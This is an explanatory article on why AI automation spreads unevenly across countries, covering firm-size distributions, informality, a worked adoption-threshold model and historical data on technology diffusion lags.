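# Firm size, informality and the uneven spread of AI automation across countries

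## How work is divided among firms in rich and poor economies

Automation is the use of machines or computer programs to do tasks that people would otherwise do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended it from repetitive work to writing, translation, customer service and, most recently, sequences of office tasks that a program completes on its own. Firms in most of the world can buy much the same AI tools, but they adopt them at very different speeds and use them for very different amounts of work. Income, electricity and schooling explain part of the difference, and the mix of firms in each economy explains another part. A business with 2 workers and a business with 2,000 face different decisions about any new technology, so a forecast of how AI will spread has to start from the number of people working in each kind of firm.

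The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that almost 90 percent of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than 10 people. More than half of all workers in these countries are self-employed. Most people in these small businesses work in farming, retail, or food and lodging.

### One shop and one factory

A woman who runs a grocery shop with her nephew might spend an hour a day on stock lists, accounts and messages to suppliers. A furniture factory with 400 employees might have a dozen clerks who do that kind of work all day.

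*Exposure* is the share of jobs or tasks that AI could do or assist, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The shopkeeper's hour and the clerks' days both count as exposed, even if the shopkeeper owns no phone. *Adoption* is a firm's actual use of a technology, at any depth. The shopkeeper is an adopter if she asks a chatbot once a month to word a complaint to a wholesaler. The factory, which has connected an AI system to its order book to schedule the machines and order the timber, is also an adopter. A survey-taker would record both as adopters, but they differ in *depth of use*, which is how much of a firm's work runs on a technology once the firm has it. Only the factory has automated anything, since its clerks no longer type purchase orders, while the shopkeeper still does all her own work with occasional help.

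Forecasters often confuse these ideas. Someone who reads "30 percent of tasks are exposed" as "AI will do 30 percent of the work" ignores whether firms adopt AI, how extensively they use it, and whether it replaces workers or helps them.

Firm size matters because of the *fixed cost of adoption*, which is what a firm of any size pays to start using a technology, including the time to learn it and reorganise around it. The factory spreads that cost over 400 people and the shop over two. Each technology therefore has an *adoption threshold*, the smallest firm size at which it saves more than it costs. The World Bank uses the name *small AI* for low-cost, task-specific tools that run on ordinary phones and weak connections, and much of the hope for these tools is that they will lower that threshold. The *adoption lag* is measured by country, as the number of years between a technology's invention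 and its first use there.

### Fragmented and concentrated economies

In a *fragmented economy*, most people work for themselves or in very small firms. In a *concentrated economy*, a large share of people work in large firms. "Concentrated" does not imply monopoly here. It is also unrelated to *supplier concentration*, which is the control of advanced AI models, chips and data centres by a few companies in a few countries. Most fragmented economies depend entirely on concentrated suppliers.

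Manufacturing offers the cleanest comparison, because a few countries count the workers in factories and workshops of every size. The economist James Tybout (2014), in *The Missing Middle, Revisited*, fitted a smooth curve to such counts and listed how far each country strayed from it. Adding his deviations back to the curve recovers the shares of manufacturing workers below, good to about two percentage points. (Rounding keeps some rows from adding to 100.)

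| Country and year | Plants with under 10 workers | 10 to 49 workers | 50 or more workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2011 | 67% | 11% | 23% |
| Indonesia, 2006 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| Mexico, 2006 | 23% | 10% | 68% |
| United States, 2006 | 4% | 16% | 79% |

These figures are old and cover only one sector. They also describe single sites, whereas forecasters usually need figures for firms. A retail chain with 200 branches of eight workers each looks like 200 small businesses in a count of sites, but it buys its software once, for 1,600 people. Counts of sites therefore understate how concentrated a rich economy is. Still, the general pattern is not in doubt. *Misallocation, establishment size, and productivity* (2014) combines censuses, surveys and registries for 134 countries and shows that the average manufacturing site is clearly larger in the more developed ones.

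### Informal firms and informal workers

Many of the small firms in a fragmented economy are also informal. An *informal firm* is a business that has not registered with the state, or has registered but operates largely outside tax and labour rules. An *informal worker* has a job with no legal or social protection, either in an informal firm or off the books in a formal one.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, expected 2.1 billion people to hold informal jobs in 2026, according to a January release reposted by the trade platform eTrade for all. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly nine in ten workers are informal, UN News (2026) reports, citing the same ILO report. The ILO's 2018 estimates, which include a breakdown by country income, put the informal share at 61 percent of workers worldwide, 67 percent in emerging countries and 90 percent in developing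 ones, according to a summary by WIEGO, a research network on informal work.

Informality shrinks as countries grow richer, but slowly. *The Long Shadow of Informality*, a World Bank book, reports that the informal share of output in emerging and developing economies has fallen by about 7 percentage points since 1990. Worldwide, however, informality rose by 0.3 percentage points between 2015 and 2025, according to mind's *Informal economy and slow wage growth hamper decent work, ILO says* (2026). Some of that rise may reflect faster job growth in poorer countries. Either way, a ten-year forecast should not assume that informal work will disappear on its own.

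According to the World Bank book, 70 percent of workers in emerging and developing economies are informal, and they produce about a third of output. This implies that an informal worker produces around a fifth as much as a formal one. The estimate is crude because measures of informal output can include sales that registered firms hide from the tax office.

Informality has two margins, which can move in opposite directions. In *Firms, Informality, and Development*, Ulyssea (2018) calls the failure to register a business the extensive margin, and the hiring of workers "off the books" by registered firms the intensive margin. *Informality*, a review of the field by Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025), describes an example from Peru, where cuts in import tariffs led to fewer informal firms but more informal work. The least productive unregistered firms went out of business, while registered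 firms responded to the same competition by hiring more people informally.

The number of informal workers does not measure the number of people in small firms, and firm size is usually the first figure to check when studying AI adoption. A worker whom a furniture factory pays in cash is informal, but he may work with the same AI system as everyone else on his shift. A registered two-person shop is formal but has only two people over whom to spread a fixed cost.

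### Why informal firms are informal

Economists have three rival accounts of what informal firms are, and each implies something different about how a cheap AI tool would affect them. In *Informality and Development*, La Porta and Shleifer (2014) tested these accounts against surveys and field experiments.

In the most hopeful view, informal owners are constrained entrepreneurs. This view goes back to the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, who argued in 1989 that corruption and red tape shut capable people out of the formal economy. If that is right, owners should register once registering becomes cheap and easy, but mostly they do not. In the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte, researchers gave one random group of firms information about how to register, and another the same information plus free registration and an accountant for a year. Neither group registered more often than firms that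 got nothing. In Sri Lanka, refunding the cost of registration also had no effect, though about half of owners registered when researchers offered them two months of a typical firm's profits. Information and personal help did raise registration in Benin, but, as Ulyssea and colleagues note, the effect vanished when the researchers repeated the exercise without the highly qualified staff who had delivered it.

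When World Bank interviewers asked owners of informal firms about obstacles, the owners named access to finance far more often than anything else. Fewer than 10 percent worried about licences, corruption or the courts.

Others see informal firms as tax avoiders that could survive in the formal economy but earn more outside it. Informal owners told interviewers that firms like theirs evade about 75 percent of taxes. The Belo Horizonte researchers also sent municipal inspectors to some firms, and a visit raised the chance of registering by 21 to 27 percentage points. An owner who registers after an inspection, instead of closing, could presumably have afforded to register all along. A Brazilian programme for the smallest businesses also fits this account. Abolishing the entry cost did not increase registrations, which rose by around 11 percent only after the government also cut taxes for registered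 owners.

La Porta and Shleifer themselves favour a third account, in which most informal firms are low-productivity businesses that seldom grow. Their evidence comes from countries where the World Bank surveyed both kinds of firm:

- The average informal firm had 4 workers and the average formal one 126.
- Informal firms added about 20 percent as much value per worker as formal firms. The range ran from 1 percent in Congo to 70 percent in Cape Verde. Informal firms also lagged well behind formal firms of the same size, so smallness alone does not explain the gap.
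- A college graduate ran 7 percent of the informal firms and 76 percent of the formal ones. The workers' schooling differed little.
- Informal firms had existed for nearly a decade on average and added jobs at half the pace of formal ones. Of the registered firms, 91 percent had been registered from the start.

Street sellers do not appear in these surveys at all, so the true gap is probably wider.

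Ulyssea argues that all three kinds of informal firm exist side by side. Using a model fitted to Brazilian data, he classed 9.3 percent of informal firms as constrained entrepreneurs, 41.9 percent as tax avoiders and 48.8 percent as too unproductive ever to become formal. La Porta and Shleifer, by contrast, find little support for the tax-avoider account. The inspection results favour Ulyssea, at least for Brazil. But Brazil is much richer than most of the countries where nine workers in ten are informal, so his percentages can't be carried over to Malawi or Nepal, where the unproductive group is likely to be larger.

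Even if the typical tiny firm does not grow, a large pool of them can supply a fair number of growing firms. Brazil created a simplified legal status for very small businesses in 2009. Finamor, Garriga and colleagues (2025) followed their owners through administrative records and found that people moving from that status accounted for nearly 20 percent of new limited liability firms in 2018. These owners had already registered, however, so they are not a sample of informal business owners.

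The effects of AI adoption depend on the mix of firm owners. A constrained entrepreneur might use a cheap tool to expand. A tax avoider may be wary of any software that records sales. An owner who sells low-quality goods to poor customers might use good advice to earn somewhat more without hiring anyone, a useful gain that will not change the structure of the economy.

### Why productive firms stay small too

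Low productivity explains why informal firms are small. It does not explain why the better firms in poor countries fail to grow and take their place. American plants that reach the age of 40 have, on average, over seven times the workforce of those in their first five years, according to Hsieh and Klenow (2014), in *The Life Cycle of Plants in India and Mexico*. Over the same span, surviving plants in India and Mexico roughly double. (An earlier draft showed no growth at all in India. People still repeat that finding, but the published figure replaces it.)

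In India and Mexico, more productive plants stop expanding too soon, as if they paid a tax that rose with their productivity. Hsieh and Klenow (2012) discuss the reasons at length in their draft. Without obstacles, productive plants would keep adding labour and equipment until an extra unit earned about the same there as anywhere else. The United States comes close to this, since a plant twice as productive as another earns only about 10 percent more per unit of labour and capital. In India and Mexico, the gap is 50 to 60 percent.

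The obstacle to firm growth may be an actual tax. Mexican payroll taxes are roughly 32 percent of the wage bill, and the economist Santiago Levy argues that officials enforce them more strictly on large firms. But Hsieh and Klenow list other possible obstacles that would look the same in the data: courts that cannot enforce a contract with a hired manager, lenders who will not finance expansion, land that is hard to buy, and high transport costs to distant customers. Electricity is another possible obstacle. In 1994–95, the largest formal plants in India generated about 30 percent of the power they used, while small plants got nearly all of theirs from the grid.

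Bergquist, Lashkari and Verhoogen (2026) complicate this picture in *Wedges*, a later review of studies that measure particular obstacles directly instead of inferring them from gaps in returns. They find that whether large firms are the ones held back depends on the obstacle. They also point out that some of the gap in returns is not a distortion, because a firm in the middle of a long investment will show unusual returns in any one year.

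AI's effect on firms in poor economies depends more on why they stay small than on how small they are. If the cause is a shortage of capable managers, a tool that keeps accounts, plans stock and drafts contracts could do some of the managers' work, and firms might grow. La Porta and Shleifer cite estimates that an extra year of a manager's schooling raises a firm's output by nearly 30 percent, against 6 or 7 percent for a worker's. If the cause is a payroll tax that inspectors collect only from larger firms, the same tool makes the owner more productive, but the owner keeps the gain and still avoids the tax by staying small. Unenforceable contracts can look like a management problem too, but an owner who is afraid to trust a stranger with the firm's money would benefit more from a working court than from AI.

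The distribution of firm sizes can give a forecaster some clues, within limits. *The Missing "Missing Middle"* (2014), by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Benjamin Olken, disputes the "missing middle", a long-standing idea in development economics that mid-sized firms are rare in poor countries because they are big enough for the tax office to notice but too small to profit from being formal. Hsieh and Olken looked at manufacturing plants in India, Indonesia and Mexico for two humps in the size distribution, one of small plants and one of large. They found no second hump and concluded that the missing middle was a misconception.

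Tybout replied that this was the wrong test, because the middle can be thinner than expected without any dip in the size distribution. Compared with his benchmark curve, the share of manufacturing workers in plants with 10 to 49 workers was 8 percentage points too low in India in 2011 and 13 points too high in the United States. When he defined the middle as plants with 50 to 200 workers, India's shortfall shrank to about 3 points, and China, then still poor, had a surplus of 15 points. His result depends on the benchmark and on where the middle starts, and he declined to say how much of it policy had caused. He also warned that enforcement varies by place and year, so a rule that holds firms back may leave no visible break at any particular size. A cluster of firms just under a legal limit is therefore good evidence that the limit constrains firms, but finding no cluster is only weak evidence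 that it has no effect.

The scarcity of mid-sized firms, whatever its cause, affects how quickly technology spreads. If the minimum plant size for adopting a technology falls from 50 workers to 10, the technology can reach another 11 percent of India's manufacturing workers, based on the shares in the table. Two-thirds of all manufacturing workers there are in plants with fewer than 10 workers. Cheaper technology may therefore lead to little new adoption until the minimum falls below 10.

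### The firms that surveys leave out

The most common measurement error in this field is to treat results from a survey that omits firms with fewer than five or ten workers as a description of the whole country. This is an easy mistake to make because tiny firms are expensive to find and many have no address on any register. The World Bank's 2026 survey of AI use, for example, covers formal firms with five or more workers in manufacturing, construction and services. This design is sensible for studying those firms, but it leaves out farms, informal businesses and nearly all of the self-employed, who make up more than half of the workforce in the poorer countries.

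A hypothetical example shows how much a survey can mislead by leaving out small firms. Suppose that in every country, 40 percent of firms with ten or more workers use an AI tool, and 5 percent of smaller firms do. A survey that covers only firms with ten or more workers would report 40 percent everywhere. That is nearly right where only 4 percent of workers are in smaller firms, as in American manufacturing, because about 39 percent of workers are then in a firm that uses AI. Where 90 percent of workers are in smaller firms, the figure is only 8.5 percent. The survey misses this difference between the two economies because its error grows with the share of workers in small firms, which is what the forecaster wants to study.

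Indian data show how to check whether a firm survey leaves out informal workers. The country's Annual Survey of Industries covers only registered plants, while a separate household-style survey covers informal ones. Hsieh and Klenow combined the two and found that informal plants held 80 percent of manufacturing jobs, so the industrial survey alone covered only a fifth of the workers. They then compared their total with India's labour force survey, which asks people about their jobs and does not depend on finding the firm. The totals for 1999–2000 were close, with 37 million manufacturing workers in the plant surveys and 35.7 million in the labour force survey. Researchers can check any survey of AI use the same way, by comparing the number of workers the surveyed firms represent with total employment. If those firms represent a fifth of workers, the survey's adoption rate applies only to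 that fifth.

Figures for large plants also need checking. In an even earlier draft, Hsieh and Klenow (2011) put most American manufacturing workers in plants with more than 800 workers. Tybout's figures show that this was wrong for at least 2006, when plants with more than 200 workers employed only about 43 percent of manufacturing workers. A forecaster who relied on the draft would greatly overestimate the share of workers in very large plants, and so would overestimate how many workers a technology suited only to those plants would reach.

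## Working out when automation pays for a firm of a given size

A short calculation gives a technology's adoption threshold. Combined with a count of firms by size, it also gives a rough forecast of how many people will work in firms that automate. The calculation requires five numbers, listed here for two made-up economies, with money amounts in dollars per year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Concentrated economy | Fragmented economy |
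|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | Pay per worker | 40,000 | 3,000 |
| $s$ | Share of the wage bill that the technology saves | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $c$ | Running cost per worker, such as a subscription | 100 | 100 |
| $F$ | Fixed cost of adoption | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| $z$ | How fast firms become rarer as size rises | 1.06 | 1.6 |

Only the 1.06 is an estimate from data, and it is shakier than it looks.

### The adoption threshold

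A firm with $n$ workers has a wage bill of $nw$. The technology saves $snw$, costs $cn$ to run, and costs $F$ on top of that. Adopting pays if

$$n(sw - c) \ge F$$

The part in brackets is the net saving per worker. Dividing both sides by it gives the adoption threshold, $n^*$:

$$n^* = \frac{F}{sw - c}$$

In the concentrated economy, automation saves 4,000 dollars of each worker's pay, or 3,900 after running costs, so the threshold is about 5 workers. In the fragmented economy, the same technology saves 300 dollars per worker, or 200 after running costs, so the threshold is 100 workers. Against a fixed cost of 20,000 dollars, a factory there with 400 employees would save 80,000 dollars a year, while a two-person shop would save 400.

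The division only makes sense when $sw$ is larger than $c$. Otherwise the firm loses money on every worker it equips, so automation doesn't pay at any size.

$F$ is a yearly figure, so a forecaster has to convert any one-off cost into an annual one. A firm that spends 50,000 dollars on data, training and reorganisation, and pays it off over three years at 10 percent interest, pays about 20,000 dollars a year.

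### From one firm to a whole economy

The next step is to find how many people work in firms above the threshold. Economists often describe firm sizes with a Pareto law, a formula for very unequal quantities. If the smallest firm has one worker, the share of firms with at least $n$ workers is $n^{-z}$. Firms with 100 or more workers are a tenth as common as firms with 10 or more when $z$ is 1, and a fortieth as common when $z$ is 1.6.

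Workers need a separate formula, because one large firm employs as many people as hundreds of small ones. Weighting each firm by its size and adding up all firms above $n^*$ gives $\frac{z}{z-1}(n^*)^{-(z-1)}$ workers per firm in the economy. Adding up all firms of any size gives $\frac{z}{z-1}$, which is also the average firm size. Dividing the one by the other leaves the share of employment in adopting firms:

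$$\text{share} = (n^*)^{-(z-1)}$$

This holds only if the threshold is at least one worker and $z$ is greater than 1. Below a threshold of one worker, every firm adopts. If $z$ is 1 or less, total employment is infinite, so the share is undefined.

With these numbers, 91 percent of workers in the concentrated economy are in firms that adopt, against 6 percent in the fragmented one. Only 18 percent and 0.06 percent of firms adopt, respectively, so a forecaster should not compare adoption measured by firms with adoption measured by workers. Each adopter saves a tenth of its wage bill, so the technology replaces about 9 percent of paid work in the concentrated economy and 0.6 percent in the fragmented one, far less than the share of workers in adopting firms.

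### How much is wages and how much is firm size

The two economies differ in both wages and firm sizes. Changing one at a time separates the causes.

| | With wages of 3,000 (threshold 100) | With wages of 40,000 (threshold about 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented firm sizes | 6% | 38% |
| Concentrated firm sizes | 76% | 91% |

Rich-country wages alone would raise the fragmented economy from 6 to 38 percent, and rich-country firm sizes alone would raise it to 76 percent. These gains sum to more than the full 84-point gap because each change adds less once the other has been made. Averaging each change's effect over the two possible orders attributes about 61 points to firm size and 23 to wages.

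Economic historians debated the same split long before AI. The economist Paul David had explained the slow spread of the reaper, a machine for cutting grain, by a threshold farm size, and he thought the price of labour relative to machines mattered most. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, combined David's threshold with the full distribution of farm sizes in Ontario. His estimates matched the reaper's actual spread, but he found that scale mattered more than wages and machine prices, and that improvements to the reaper mattered more than either. He also found that small changes in wages or farm size had little effect on adoption until the threshold reached sizes at which many farms were clustered, and then they had a large effect.

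Pomfret traced the disagreement to David's comparison of the threshold with the average farm. Using the average firm would be just as misleading here. It has about 18 workers in the concentrated economy and 2.7 in the fragmented one, so a forecast based only on averages would have every firm adopting in the first economy and none in the second.

### How far to trust the Pareto law

*U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) fitted the law to 1997 data on American firms. The published version gives the commonly used exponent of 1.06. The preprint gives 1.01 for firms with employees and 0.96 after adding 15.5 million businesses without employees. These small differences determine whether the employment formula works.

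The formula has a more serious problem at the top of the distribution. With $z$ at 1.06, it places 44 percent of all workers in firms with more than about 797,000 employees, but Axtell's table contains no firm that large. Multiplying his count of firms in each size class by the class's geometric midpoint gives a better estimate. By that estimate, about 95 percent of employees were in firms with five or more workers, compared with 91 percent under the formula, but only about 61 percent were in firms with more than 121 workers, compared with 75 percent. The 76 percent in the table should therefore be in the low sixties. Firm size still accounts for more of the gap than wages do, though by less than two to one.

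Later work with confidential census records supports this. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, found that the best-fitting Pareto exponent is well below 1, and that a lognormal curve, which has a thinner upper tail, fits better. In the 2023 published version, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf*, a mixture of the two curves fit best. The Pareto formula is useful for understanding how the variables are related. For a forecast, it is better to read the share above the threshold directly from a table of employment by firm size, if one is available.

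Poor countries seldom have such a table, and the 1.6 for the fragmented economy is a guess. One check is the World Bank's figure of almost 90 percent of workers in businesses with fewer than 10 people, which implies a $z$ of about 2. *Distortions, Informality, and the Firm Size Distribution* (Abreha, Cirera and colleagues, 2025) provides a second check, using business censuses from Cameroon, Ghana and Rwanda that include unregistered firms. Their totals work out at 3.2 to 5.3 workers per establishment. The average size under the Pareto law is $z/(z-1)$, so $z$ would be between about 1.2 and 1.5.

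At a threshold of 100, adopting firms employ 1 percent of workers if $z$ is 2, but between 12 and 34 percent in the three censuses. Much of this gap probably arises because the censuses leave out street sellers and most or all farms, where very small businesses dominate. A forecaster therefore has to decide which workers the forecast covers before choosing $z$.

A single curve may also be the wrong shape. In the same three countries, formal establishments are between 7 and 14 percent of the total but employ between 40 and 54 percent of the workers. The formal and informal sectors are almost two separate economies, and modelling them separately would be safer. Size also differs by industry. *On Average Establishment Size across Sectors and Countries* (Bento and Restuccia, 2019) puts the average American establishment at 22 people in manufacturing and 5 in services. If these averages are used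 to set $z$, a threshold of 5 would cover 92 percent of manufacturing workers but only 66 percent of service workers, and much of the work that AI software can do is in services.

### What happens when the fixed cost falls

If $F$ is zero, $n$ drops out of the calculation, so adopting pays for a firm of any size whenever $sw$ is greater than $c$. With the numbers used here, any firm that pays more than 1,000 dollars a year per worker should adopt, and adoption reaches 100 percent in both economies.

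A low setup cost does not guarantee this result. Suppose the running cost is 400 dollars per worker instead of 100. Firms in the concentrated economy are barely affected, since they still save 3,600 dollars per worker after paying it. Firms in the fragmented economy would save 300 dollars and pay 400, so none of them adopts, however large. Low wages make the subscription price decisive, which forecasters in rich countries can easily miss. The smallest firms are the most exposed to this price because they tend to pay the lowest wages, but the model omits this difference by assuming a single wage.

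Between these extremes, coverage depends on how $F$ compares with local savings. Cutting $F$ from 20,000 to 2,000 dollars lowers the fragmented economy's threshold to 10 workers and raises coverage from 6 to 25 percent. Another tenfold cut would raise coverage to 100 percent. The full forecast needs to address how quickly fixed costs are falling, but even the starting level is questionable, because $F$ may not be the same in both economies.

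A firm pays part of its fixed cost in local wages, for the hours that staff spend learning the system and rearranging their work. *Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2023) goes further and scales the fixed cost with the economy's total output, but it does this for modelling reasons and offers no evidence on poor countries. If $F$ did shrink in line with wages, it would be 1,500 dollars in the fragmented economy, the threshold would fall to between 7 and 8 workers, and coverage would be 30 percent. If only half of it did, coverage would be 9 percent. How far $F$ shrinks depends on how much of it is local labour and how much is foreign software or consultants at world prices.

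### Firms that rent or share

The threshold assumes that every firm pays the whole fixed cost itself, but the history of the reaper shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. Rhodes (2016), in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, recounts the economist Alan Olmstead's objection to David in the 1970s that farmers often used one machine on several farms, so the break-even calculation should have covered all the grain the machine cut, not just the grain on its owner's land. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, later gathered data on early reaper buyers. A surprisingly large number were small farmers, and local markets and exchanges for reaping services had helped the machine spread. Pomfret had looked for such sharing in Ontario and found nothing to overturn his model, so sharing may depend on local institutions as much as on the machine.

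In the model, firms that share divide $F$ among themselves. Fifty two-person shops that split one fixed cost reach the threshold of 100 together. The same logic applies to workshops that rent machines by the hour, as many in Uganda do.

For AI, the sharing usually happens through a supplier that builds a system once and sells it to thousands of customers. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this matters for computer vision, which covers tasks such as spotting defects in photographs. It compares the cost of training a system for each of 420 tasks in the American economy with the pay of the people who do them. When each firm has to develop its own system, the work worth automating accounts for only 10.8 percent of the pay for these tasks, and more than 99.99 percent of firms automate nothing. That 10.8 percent rises to 96.7 percent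 when firms in the same narrow industry share a system, and to 99.6 percent when the whole economy shares one.

These percentages would be far too high as a forecast of adoption. The shared cost in the study is that of developing the AI, which a supplier can spread over its customers. It can't spread the time each shopkeeper spends putting her stock list in order. So $F$ can be split into a supplier's part, which shrinks as customers multiply, and the firm's own part, which doesn't. If 18,000 of the 20,000 dollars were development costs that a supplier could spread thinly, the remaining 2,000 would still leave the threshold at 10 workers, too high for the businesses where most people in poor countries work.

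### Better output, scarce credit and uneven savings

An owner may not want to save labour at all. Saving a tenth of the wage bill in a two-person shop means freeing a fifth of one worker's time, and the owner can't lay off a fifth of a worker. The saving is only worth money if the worker uses that time to serve more customers or do something else of value. The owner may also gain from fewer mistakes, better stock or a wider market, which are not included in $s$. Adding a gain of $g$ dollars per worker changes the threshold to $F/(sw + g - c)$. In the fragmented economy, a $g$ of 200 dollars halves the threshold to 50 and raises coverage from 6 to nearly 10 percent.

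Some evidence suggests that small firms automate in order to grow. Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, followed Portuguese firms that made large purchases of imported automation equipment. Employment then rose in the small firms and fell in the larger ones. A model that includes only saved wages would omit this growth motive and probably set small firms' threshold for automating too high.

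Expensive credit, by contrast, raises the firm size at which automation pays. At 40 percent interest instead of 10, the same outlay of 50,000 dollars costs about 31,000 a year, and the fragmented economy's threshold rises from 100 workers to 157. An owner who can't borrow at all is worse off, and may have to pass up an investment that would pay for itself. Choices' *Extension's Role in Reducing Uncertainty for New Technology Adoption* makes this point about farm machinery, where large upfront costs weigh most on small farms with tight budgets. Software subscriptions reduce the problem by turning part of the outlay into a running cost.

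The model also holds $s$ constant across firm sizes, and the evidence on that is mixed. Li and colleagues' results imply that $s$ should rise with scale, because a larger user can justify a more accurate system. On a hard recognition task with 500 possible answers, their small training setup replaced 35 percent of the labour and their medium one 75 percent. Data on actual use point the other way. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that American public companies in the top 5 percent by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, but that among the buyers, larger companies used it less per employee. Every company in that sample is large by ordinary standards, so the same pattern may not hold between firms with 10 employees and firms with 100. The result does suggest that the share of employment in adopting firms will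 overstate how much work the technology does in the biggest ones.

### From one threshold to many

In Hubmer and Restrepo's recent model, a firm decides whether to automate task by task, rather than once for the whole firm, and pays a separate fixed cost for each task it automates. A carmaker that wants robots to weld must pay engineers to reorganise the line, and must pay again if it later wants to automate painting. Each task therefore has its own size threshold, above which automating it is worthwhile. Small firms automate few tasks or none, and the largest come close to automating everything that machines can do more cheaply. Size therefore affects how much a firm automates as well as whether it automates at all. On this view, robots would have a higher threshold than software because fitting them into a plant costs so much.

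In the same theory, a fall in equipment prices can lead large firms to automate more tasks while the median firm still finds the fixed cost too high and keeps relying on labour. Hubmer and Restrepo use this to explain why labour's share of income in American manufacturing fell steeply overall between 1982 and 2012, but not in the typical firm.

Adoption also changes the firm sizes that the calculation takes as given. In the model in Mileni Munari's *Beyond Skills* (2025), which was tested on French manufacturing data, firms that automate cut their costs, lower their prices and take customers from firms that don't. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, found similar feedback in farming, where larger farms were more likely to buy tractors and tractors made farms larger. Combining a threshold with today's firm sizes is therefore better for forecasting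 a few years ahead than several decades ahead, because over decades adopters could grow and come to employ much of the workforce.

Which firms adopt AI also affects wages. In London Business School's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it*, the economist Joseba Martinez argues that wages rise across an industry when its least productive firms automate, because those firms set the floor for everyone's pay. When only the leading firms become more productive, most workers' wages may not rise.

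### Signs of a wrong threshold

The clearest warning is steady adoption by firms far below the threshold. If ordinary ten-worker firms in the fragmented economy were buying the technology, the model would have to be wrong by a factor of ten somewhere. Either the fixed cost is at most 2,000 dollars or the net gain per worker is at least 2,000. Asking the owners a few questions can usually tell which:

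- Do they own the system, rent it or share it?
- Did they buy it to save labour or to sell more?
- Is it the same technology, or only a chatbot on a phone, which has almost no fixed cost?

If large firms don't automate when the calculation suggests it would pay, they may lack credit, or the forecaster may have overestimated the saving $s$. If adoption is low among firms of every size, the forecaster should check the estimates of the saving and the running cost before blaming firm size.

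Real data will never show adoption jumping from no firms to all firms at a single size, because costs and savings differ between firms of the same size. Hubmer and Restrepo cite a survey of 300,000 American firms in which the largest 1 percent in each industry were 1.7 times as likely to use automation technologies, and 3 times as likely to use robots, as firms somewhat above the middle in size. If a sharp threshold had separated the two groups, all of the largest firms and none of the smaller ones would have adopted.

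This spread in fixed costs affects the forecast. Suppose half the firms in the fragmented economy face a fixed cost of 2,000 dollars and the other half 38,000. The average is still 20,000, but coverage is 15 percent instead of 6, because the lower cost brings in far more workers than the higher cost excludes. A forecast that uses only the average cost will be too low wherever most workers are in firms below the threshold. Running the calculation over a range of fixed costs and averaging the results corrects this.

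## How soon past technologies reached poorer countries, and how deeply they were used

The threshold calculation shows which firms would gain from a technology, but not how soon they will use it. To estimate that, a forecaster can start from a base rate, the usual outcome in similar past cases. Economists' data on the spread of technologies over two centuries provide two base rates, one for how long a technology took to reach a country and one for how much the country then used it. Over most of that period, poorer countries were catching up with richer ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling behind in how much they used them.

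### Inferring an arrival date from a usage curve

Yearly figures often start some time after a technology's first use in a country, so researchers have to infer the arrival date. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates it from the shape of the curve of use over time, for 15 technologies in 166 countries, covering transport, telecommunications, computing, health care, steel and electricity. Use of a new technology grows very fast at first and then slows towards a steady trend, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently.

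In simplified form, the curve is

$$y = a + bt + c\,\ln(t - \tau - D)$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of the amount in use in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the adoption lag, so the term in brackets is the number of years since the technology arrived. $a$ sets the height of the whole curve, $b$ is the steady trend and $c$ is the strength of the early burst.

The burst raises growth by $c$ divided by the years since arrival. Suppose telephone use in some country grew 10 percentage points faster than its long-run trend in 1950 and 5 points faster in 1960. The extra growth halves when the time since arrival doubles, so that time must have gone from 10 years in 1950 to 20 in 1960. Telephones therefore arrived in 1940, a lag of 64 years after their invention in 1876.

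The full version also adjusts for income and wages, and assumes that the curve bends the same way in every country. It fails when the data begin after the curve has flattened. It can also mislead if something else bends the curve, such as a government suddenly licensing new telephone companies. In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn obtained precise and plausible lags for only two-thirds of their 1,278 country-technology pairs.

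The average adoption lag is 45 years in the published paper and was 47 in the draft. The standard deviation in the draft was 39 years, so the average alone is a poor forecast for any particular case. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explained 18 percent. Choosing the right comparison technologies therefore improves a forecast more than choosing the right comparison countries. Lags shortened throughout the two centuries, a trend that began long before computers.

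### Shorter lags, wider gaps in use

How much a country uses a technology matters as much as when it first gets it. Two countries can get electricity in the same year and still use very different amounts decades later. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated both the arrival date and the depth of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compared each country's depth of use with the average of 17 rich "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan.

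The measure of depth describes a whole country, so it reflects both how many firms adopt a technology and how much each one uses it. The fragmented economy in the threshold calculation, where only 6 percent of workers were in adopting firms, would score low even if those firms automated heavily.

| Technology | Invention date | Average lag (years) | Average depth of use (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
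| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Across all 25 technologies, the average lag is 42 years and the average depth is 47 percent. Comin and Mestieri in one place describe the 47 percent as the figure for non-Western countries, but their sample counts show that it includes Western ones. Without the Western countries, the average depth is about 36 percent. The depths in the table also include Western countries, so they all overstate how deeply poorer countries used the technologies.

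These figures are already adjusted for the fact that richer countries buy more of everything. Raw differences are much larger. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that adoption levels for a typical technology vary about five times as much across countries as income per person does.

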